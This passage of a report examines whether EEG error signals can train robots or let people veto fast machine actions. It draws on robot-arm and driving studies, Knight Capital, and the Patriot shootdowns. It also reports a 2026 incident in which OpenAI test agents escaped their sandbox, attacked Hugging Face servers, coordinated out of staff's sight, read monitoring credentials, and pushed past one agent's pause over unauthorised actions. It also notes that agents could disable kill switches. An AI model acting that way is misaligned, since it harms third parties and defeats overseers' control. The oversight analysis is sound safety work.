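| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

This time a weight of 0.3 was best, and 0.5 was worse than having no brain signal. The researchers conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in their results collisions fell only at 0.5 and, slightly, at 0.3. Collisions also varied so much (standard deviations of 9 to 16) that these differences are weak evidence of any effect.

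They suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm overcautious. As an invented example, suppose finishing the task earns 100 points, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the decoder's *p* averages 0.4 while the arm stands still and 0.6 while it moves among the obstacles, however well it is doing. Over an episode at weight α, standing still earns 100α points and moving loses 100α. Moving therefore earns more on average only if the arm's chance of finishing the task is above 2α. That threshold is 20% at a weight of 0.1 and 60% at 0.3. At 0.5, moving never earns more than standing still, even if the arm always finishes.

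The general reason is a result that Andrew Ng and two co-workers proved in 1999. An extra reward is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it is the change in some score of the machine's situation from one step to the next. A penalty for ErrPs doesn't have that form, so weighting it heavily enough can leave the machine learning a different task.

In both studies, the researchers trained a decoder for each of the 12 people on the other 11, then used it to train arms with feedback from that person's EEG, using five different random starts. In the July study, most decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time and a few were barely above chance. In the later study, feedback from nearly all 12 people sped up learning compared with the sparse reward, including feedback from people with mediocre decoders, which fits the averaging argument.

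The replayed EEG is a more serious problem than the decoders' accuracy. It came from people who had watched a different robot, so it can't contain reactions to what this arm did. The feedback could contain information about the arm only if a program replayed a recording of an error when the arm did something wrong and a recording of a correct action when it didn't. Something other than a person would then have decided what counted as wrong, and neither paper explains how the recordings were matched to the arm's movements. If a program did the matching, the studies show that an arm can learn despite a decoder's realistic mistakes, but not that it can learn from people's reactions.

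This also undermines one of the July study's interpretations. The arms trained on ErrPs took less direct paths than those trained with the dense reward, and the researchers explain that the aim was to follow the user's preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. But the people in the dataset never saw this table, so their EEG contains no preferences about it.

*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a check that measures how much EEG improves each of a system's predictions, then repeats the measurement with the EEG shuffled, so that each prediction receives brain data from another moment. If the shuffled EEG helps as much, the improvement didn't come from the brain's response to that event. Neither arm study ran such a comparison, which would show whether the arms learned from the content of the signal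 or merely benefited from an extra reward at every step.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

An ErrP indicates that something went wrong but not what. The Neural Value Alignment project tries to separate two cases. KAIST, a South Korean research university, and Microsoft Research Asia announced it on September 11, 2026. The paper, by Xin Xu and co-workers, had appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August.

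The team recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks. They looked for a reward prediction error, which occurs when the AI pursues the wrong goal, and a state prediction error, which occurs when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way. If someone wants a drink, a robot that puts their cup in the dishwasher has the wrong goal, while one that brings a bottle of water instead of the cup has the right goal but does something unexpected. The team found a different EEG pattern for each error and a third when both occurred at once, and trained a neural network to tell the three patterns apart.

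After a state prediction error, the AI keeps the goal and changes its method, but after a reward prediction error it tries again to infer what the person wants. In simulations where a person's goal suddenly changed, a system using both signals adapted faster than systems using only one of them or only the person's visible behaviour. It also adapted faster than existing methods when some of the brain feedback was missing.

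*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) reports that the method could let an AI correct itself in real time. So far, the correction has only been simulated, using brain signals from real people. The announcement doesn't give the number of people, the decoder's accuracy or the size of the advantage, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work outside the simulation.

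If the distinction between wrong goals and odd methods holds up, it would help a veto as well as a learner. In the earlier example, a robot took 100 wrong actions and 500 correct but puzzling ones, so a perfect detector of surprise had a precision of 17%. If a decoder could also tell wrong goals from odd methods 80% of the time, and all 100 errors involved wrong goals, it would stop 80 of the errors and 100 of the correct actions, for a precision of 44%. But some dangerous actions have the right goal. A robot that brings the right knife, but blade first, would produce a state prediction error, and a system that treated this as only a difference in method would let the robot continue.

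### A car trained on drivers' reactions

In another approach, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' EEG, trained a neural network to predict the brain response from camera images, and used the predictions to train a self-driving car in simulation (*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*). The car's training and driving required no further EEG.

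Researchers analysed 20 of the 32 people who drove in virtual reality, excluding those who felt sick or weren't engaged enough. In one scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning every four to seven seconds. In the other, they turned left through traffic that didn't give way. The sudden braking produced a P300, a positive wave between 300 and 500 ms. It was much larger when people braked themselves than when an AI system handled the pedals and they only steered, which is another hint that a supervisor's brain responds less than a driver's.

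The network learned to sort scenes by whether they had produced a strong response, and was right 82% of the time. During training, the simulated car lost up to one point for each step in a scene that the network predicted would produce a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one point for each step it stood still, and gained points for keeping a good distance from the car ahead. The car therefore lost points for situations that would alarm a driver, before any accident happened.

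The researchers scored each car from 0 to 100 according to how much of the route it completed and how often it crashed.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 | 45 |
| Safety-constrained reinforcement learning | 35 | 32 |
| Learning with human interventions | 44 | 31 |
| Imitating human drivers | 55 | 29 |
| Reward learned from people's choices between clips | 66 | 49 |
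| Reward predicted from brain responses | 79 | 57 |

EEG feedback gave a large gain over plain reinforcement learning in the braking scenario. Its lead over training on people's choices between clips isn't convincing, because the team trained only five cars per method and the two scores had standard deviations of 31 and 39 points. It is also unclear whether EEG saves effort. Three people spent about ten hours in total choosing between clips. For the braking scenario alone, 20 drivers each did four sessions of about six minutes, or about eight hours in total, not counting the time to fit 64 electrodes.

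The signal also isn't an ErrP, because the drivers reacted to another car braking, not to a machine's mistake. The car therefore learned to avoid demanding situations but received no judgment of its own driving. None of the comparisons used a simpler rule to penalise the same scenes, such as whether the car ahead was braking nearby, so it isn't clear how much the brain data added. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the network works only for the scenario it learned from.

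### What repetition doesn't fix

Averaging over many tries removes a decoder's mistakes only if they don't favour one action over another. Suppose a robot can place a part correctly with a fast swing of the arm, or slightly out of position with a slow one. The fast swing startles the worker, so the decoder flags it 60% of the time and flags the slow one 40% of the time. After one try of each, the feedback could favour either action, but after 100 tries of each, the robot would prefer the misplaced part with a probability of about 99.8%.

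A robot probably can't learn from errors that people don't notice, since the cursor experiment by Iwane and colleagues gave little evidence that a decoder can detect them. If an error and a correct action get the same average feedback, the robot can't learn from that feedback which is better, however many times it repeats them. Feedback from several people would average out one person's quirks, but it wouldn't help with errors that none of them notice.

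The response also partly reflects surprise, so a robot trained on it may learn to be predictable instead of correct. This isn't always bad, since a predictable robot is easier and probably safer to work beside. But a robot that found a better way to assemble a part would receive a penalty until its supervisor got used to the method, and might give it up before then.

A learner can also get the highest feedback for errors that produce no ErrP, either because they are too small or gradual to notice or because the person is looking away. Reinforcement learning can't distinguish these errors from correct actions unless the task reward does. The studies of simulated arms couldn't have revealed this problem because nobody was watching the arms. A live experiment could look for it by checking the robot's work independently and comparing how often it erred with how often people reacted.

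Above all, learning can't prevent the first harmful act. In the knife example, a decoder with 70% accuracy needed 11 blade-first handovers for its majority vote to be right 92% of the time, and one of those handovers might have cut somebody. Teaching suits errors that are frequent, minor and repeatable, such as a misread gesture. It can also work for many dangerous errors if the robot makes them in simulation or with a blunt plastic knife. When an error happens only once and can't be undone, the signal should stop the machine at once.

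One decoder could do both jobs. The robot would stop only when *p* was very high, while the learning program would use every value of *p*, including those too low to justify a stop. But if the teaching succeeds, the veto's precision falls because errors become rarer. It may therefore make sense to use the ErrP mainly during training, when errors are common and the researchers can keep them harmless, and to give the trained robot's supervisor a stop button.

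## Could it keep people in decisions made at machine speed?

In share trading, air defence and computer security, machines act so fast or so often that people no longer approve each action. An ErrP could let them veto an action only if someone was watching, recognised the mistake at once and was a fraction of a second too late to stop it by hand. Most of the best-documented failures in these fields did not meet those conditions.

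### Price swings that end before anyone can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for price swings too fast for people to influence. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), defines a swing as a run of at least ten price changes in the same direction that moves a stock by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. The team found 18,520 such swings between 2006 and 2011, at least 12 per trading day. Some lasted only 25 ms. Swings of 100 to 200 ms were about ten times as common as swings of 900 to 1,000 ms.

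The sizes of swings longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary price movements over longer periods. The pattern broke down for crashes shorter than about 650 ms and upward spikes shorter than about 950 ms. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point where people drop out and only programs remain. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 ms just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In their model, many programs follow the same few simple strategies, so they often buy or sell together and the price jumps. But the team had no data on who made the trades, and they accept that other explanations are possible.

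A 25 ms crash is over long before anyone could stop it by pressing a button or through a decoder, which needs 500 to 830 ms (see the section on speed). A few of the longest swings leave enough time for a decoder, but only if a trader is looking at that stock when the swing happens.

A later study casts doubt on whether stopping one program would help. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 of these swings among 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, a third of them on a single day. They attribute the swings to brief shortages of buy and sell offers, which can arise whether people or programs withdraw the offers. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened on average before a swing began, so software could watch for that. Most prices also stayed near the extreme they had reached for at least the next few trades, so one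 can't rely on the market to undo the damage by itself.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a fault that lasted 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. On the eighth, some customer orders activated old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

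Knight had 89 minutes of warning before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it ran. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

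Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second, so stopping half a second earlier would have saved about $85,000, or 0.02% of its total loss.

An ErrP had its best chance of helping when senior staff first saw the position. If one of them had sensed that something was wrong and a system had halted trading in response, it could have saved most of the 45 minutes. However, they saw a growing number with no limit next to it, and people's responses to gradual errors are hard to detect. A decoder sensitive enough to pick up such a response would probably also have halted trading on many ordinary mornings.

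### Shooting down friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. It had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

The crews had little time, but far more than a brain signal takes. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. A crew has only part of that, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Even a tenth of the shorter flight would be about 20 seconds.

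The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several other causes. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing noted that exercises had already revealed this weakness. Patriot batteries also had poor links to other radars and command posts. A British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado thought that a better picture of the wider operation would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

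The Defense Science Board also criticised how people used the system. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. With up to 60 batteries, each able to observe many of those flights, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown.

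An ErrP wouldn't have helped an operator who trusted the screen. If the screen showed a missile, the operator would have seen no mistake in firing. But suppose the operators had known the truth in all 11 engagements, nine right and two wrong, and had worn caps with the same error rates as the robot-arm decoder. On average, the veto would have stopped 1.4 of the two wrong shots and 1.2 of the nine correct ones. According to the MIT slides, failing to launch could cause thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft could cause fewer than ten. So the veto might have done more harm than good.

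The Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army briefing went further, recommending running Patriot manually. Operators would then also need the information and skill to judge each target. In an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s writes that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to get right.

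### An attack that ran for days

Computer break-ins can spread in seconds. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Among criminal attacks in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) adds that in one case data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the threat look urgent. Still, 27 seconds is more than 30 times as long as the slowest decoder in the speed comparison takes, so it is too short mainly for organisations where nobody is watching.

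The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much slower. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and went looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in to July 11 and describes a wider intrusion over the following days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers.

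People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to the agents and saw that they were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the service, staff took it offline and closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day.

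The agents' messages show that one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused until another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A person could easily have stepped in within six minutes, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have been reading the board.

| Case | Time available | What failed | Would a faster signal have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
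| Ultrafast price swings | 0.025 to 1.5 seconds | Too little time | Only in the longest swings, if someone was watching |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of emails | Nobody read the warnings, and the display showed no limits | Very little |
| Patriot shootdowns | Probably 20 seconds or more | Misplaced trust and an incomplete picture | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks from first alert to break-in | Staff misjudged the alert, then nobody was watching | No |

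A faster signal helps only when the problem is a lack of time, and only if the harm comes after the decoder has detected the error signal but before the person could have acted by hand. For someone who needs two seconds to reach a button, that range is about 0.5 to 2 seconds.

### Making room for a veto

Designers can slow the machine down instead of speeding up the person. The simplest design holds every action for a fixed time and carries it out unless someone objects. This also allows time-locked detection, because the display time of each action is known.

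In a market, the delay would have to apply to everyone, or competitors would trade first. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds to remove the advantage of the fastest traders, but an ErrP would need a delay over 2,000 times longer. Traders could also be judging orders by out-of-date prices. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading in one stock on an ordinary day, during which the system reported successive trades in batches, some time after they had happened.

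A person also has to understand an action before they can react to it. If a decoder needs 0.5 to 0.8 seconds of EEG, holding the action for one second leaves the person 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to understand it. People read about four words per second, so they could read one or two words in that time. That may be long enough to see a robot arm turn the wrong way, but not to check a computer command.

The hold also needs a default. With an ErrP veto, a machine goes ahead unless it detects an error signal, so it would go ahead if its supervisor had fallen asleep. OpenAI has since moved towards the opposite default. Severe alerts from its monitoring system page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on terminating the activity automatically if nobody responds.

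### How many actions can one person review?

With a one-second hold and one action at a time, a person can see at most 3,600 actions per hour. Suppose 1% are errors, the decoder has the robot-arm experiment's rates, and the person needs ten seconds to check each stop. The average time per action is then

1 + 10 × (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.132) = 2.38 seconds

which reduces capacity to about 1,500 actions per hour. The last row of the table replaces the EEG with the squeezed ball from the section on false stops. It assumes that every squeeze comes within the second, which is optimistic because the median took 0.72 seconds.

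| Method | Actions per hour | Errors caught | Errors missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrP, ignoring time spent on stops | 3,600 | 25 | 11 | 470 |
| ErrP, ten seconds per stop | 1,515 | 11 | 5 | 198 |
| Squeezed ball, ten seconds per stop | 3,190 | 31 | 1 | 9 |

The ErrP decoder spares the person a hand movement, but dealing with its stops, nearly all of them false, takes up well over half of the hour. Nobody could sustain that pace for a full shift. In the flight simulator study by Somon and colleagues, the brain's response to errors weakened within a session even at a much slower pace.

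At Knight's rate of 4 million trades in 45 minutes, reviewing every trade this way would take about 3,500 people. A few people could have reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) reports involved about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, or one every 20 to 25 seconds on average. But Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed, and that together they gradually opened a path for the attackers. A reviewer seeing them one by one might have found little to object to. OpenAI would also have had to hold every action its agents took until someone reviewed it, including the legitimate ones, of which there were presumably far more.

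### Holding, reversing and planning

A more practical design holds only the actions that look risky. OpenAI describes such a system in its coding product, where a second AI model reviews any action that needs special permission before it runs and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions examined from the July attack, but the tests came after the attack, so OpenAI already knew what to look for.

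Suppose a machine takes 100,000 actions per hour and 100 are errors. A filter holds 1,000 actions for a supervisor to review, including 90 of the errors. Using the same decoder, the supervisor would catch 63 errors and miss 27, with about 120 false stops. The other ten errors would pass the filter unseen. The number of stops is workable, but the filter also removes most of the reason for using an ErrP, because the supervisor has 3.6 seconds for each held action, which is enough to press a button in many tasks. If the filter held only 100 actions, the supervisor would have 36 seconds for each and could read what the machine was about to do.

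Sometimes the machine can act first and people can reverse the action later, as with file edits that have backups and some payments. People can take their time over this, so it doesn't need a fast signal either, although an ErrP could mark moments that someone should look at again. Other actions can't be undone. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make a stolen file secret again, and nobody can reverse a missile strike. Knight couldn't simply cancel the positions that caused its loss.

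People can also supervise plans and leave the individual actions to the machine. Patriot crews could do this by marking out safe corridors for friendly aircraft hours before anyone has to decide whether to fire, as the Defense Science Board recommended. At Knight, a person could have checked all 212 customer orders in about 35 minutes, at ten seconds each, but would have found nothing wrong, because the orders were correct and the fault lay in how the system carried them out. Supervising plans therefore works only if something else checks that the actions match the plan. According to the SEC, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it.

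### Brain interfaces for overseeing AI

*Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* is a talk by Tom Burns, published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. Burns examines whether brain interfaces could help people oversee advanced AI in real time, intervene faster and improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He considers whether this is technically and economically feasible within five years and aims to produce a research roadmap. The project is at an early stage, and its summary reports no experiments and doesn't commit to a particular brain signal.

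Such research could have benefits beyond speed. If AI systems become much more capable, people may need to tell them more than a stop button can, such as how much they doubt a plan or which part of it worries them. An EEG response is graded, at least for small errors, and a person produces it without putting the doubt into words. Implanted electrodes could let a system read more. Studying whether such a system is feasible costs little compared with building one.

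The case against is that people's understanding limits oversight more than their speed does. A brain interface can't help a supervisor who doesn't know that an AI agent's command is dangerous, and this will happen more often as agents become more capable. One person follows roughly one stream of events at a time, however quickly a computer can read their reactions. False stops use up the supervisor's attention, and a dishonest agent could learn to act in ways that look normal. In the Hugging Face attack, oversight lacked someone to read the message board and a rule for acting on what they read. The brain signal has also had only a handful of live tests on robots in two decades, so five years is a short time to expect much from it.

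John and colleagues propose using EEG to warn when a supervisor is overloaded. This could help with one of the failures in the table, the lack of anyone watching, but a login prompt or an eye-tracking camera might do so more cheaply.

### Limits and automatic kill switches

A software limit stops a machine when a measurable quantity crosses a threshold, without anyone having to notice the problem or wear an EEG cap. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the faulty trades accumulated, but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about 0.8 seconds, roughly when an ErrP decoder would have reached its first decision.

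A US rule already required brokers to have automatic limits of this sort, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under it. The firm was familiar with the technique, since it had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

A limit covers only what its designers thought to measure. It could have counted Knight's trades, but it wouldn't have identified a Patriot target as a Tornado. It also produces false stops, for example on an unusually busy day. A person can catch something nobody foresaw, such as a robot arm about to knock over a ladder, but a stop button would produce fewer false stops than an ErrP.

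Any stop signal also needs a switch that the machine can't interfere with. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An agent with that kind of access might disable a kill switch, and an ErrP decoder that sends its signal over the same network would be equally exposed. OpenAI now calls for several independent controls, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. For a robot, the equivalent is a switch that cuts the power without going through the robot's software.

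### What European law asks of a stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the stop button or similar procedure to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. A robot that freezes while holding a heavy part over someone's hand has stopped, but it isn't in a safe state.

The article requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't set a maximum time for stopping the system. It also requires that overseers understand the system's limits, can detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. These requirements address the failures at Knight and in the Patriot batteries more directly than a faster signal would.

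An ErrP veto might count as a "similar procedure", but it would be a weak basis for compliance on its own. The Act requires that people can decide to intervene, and an ErrP is involuntary. The robot-arm decoder also missed 30% of errors. A provider would presumably still have to supply an ordinary stop control.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they begin on August 2, 2028.

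Even then, Article 14 would not apply to the cases in this section. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, which covers Patriot, and it generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, which would probably cover OpenAI's tests. Share trading isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A separate EU rule requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This function would have helped at Knight only if someone had decided to use it, and it would not have reversed completed trades.
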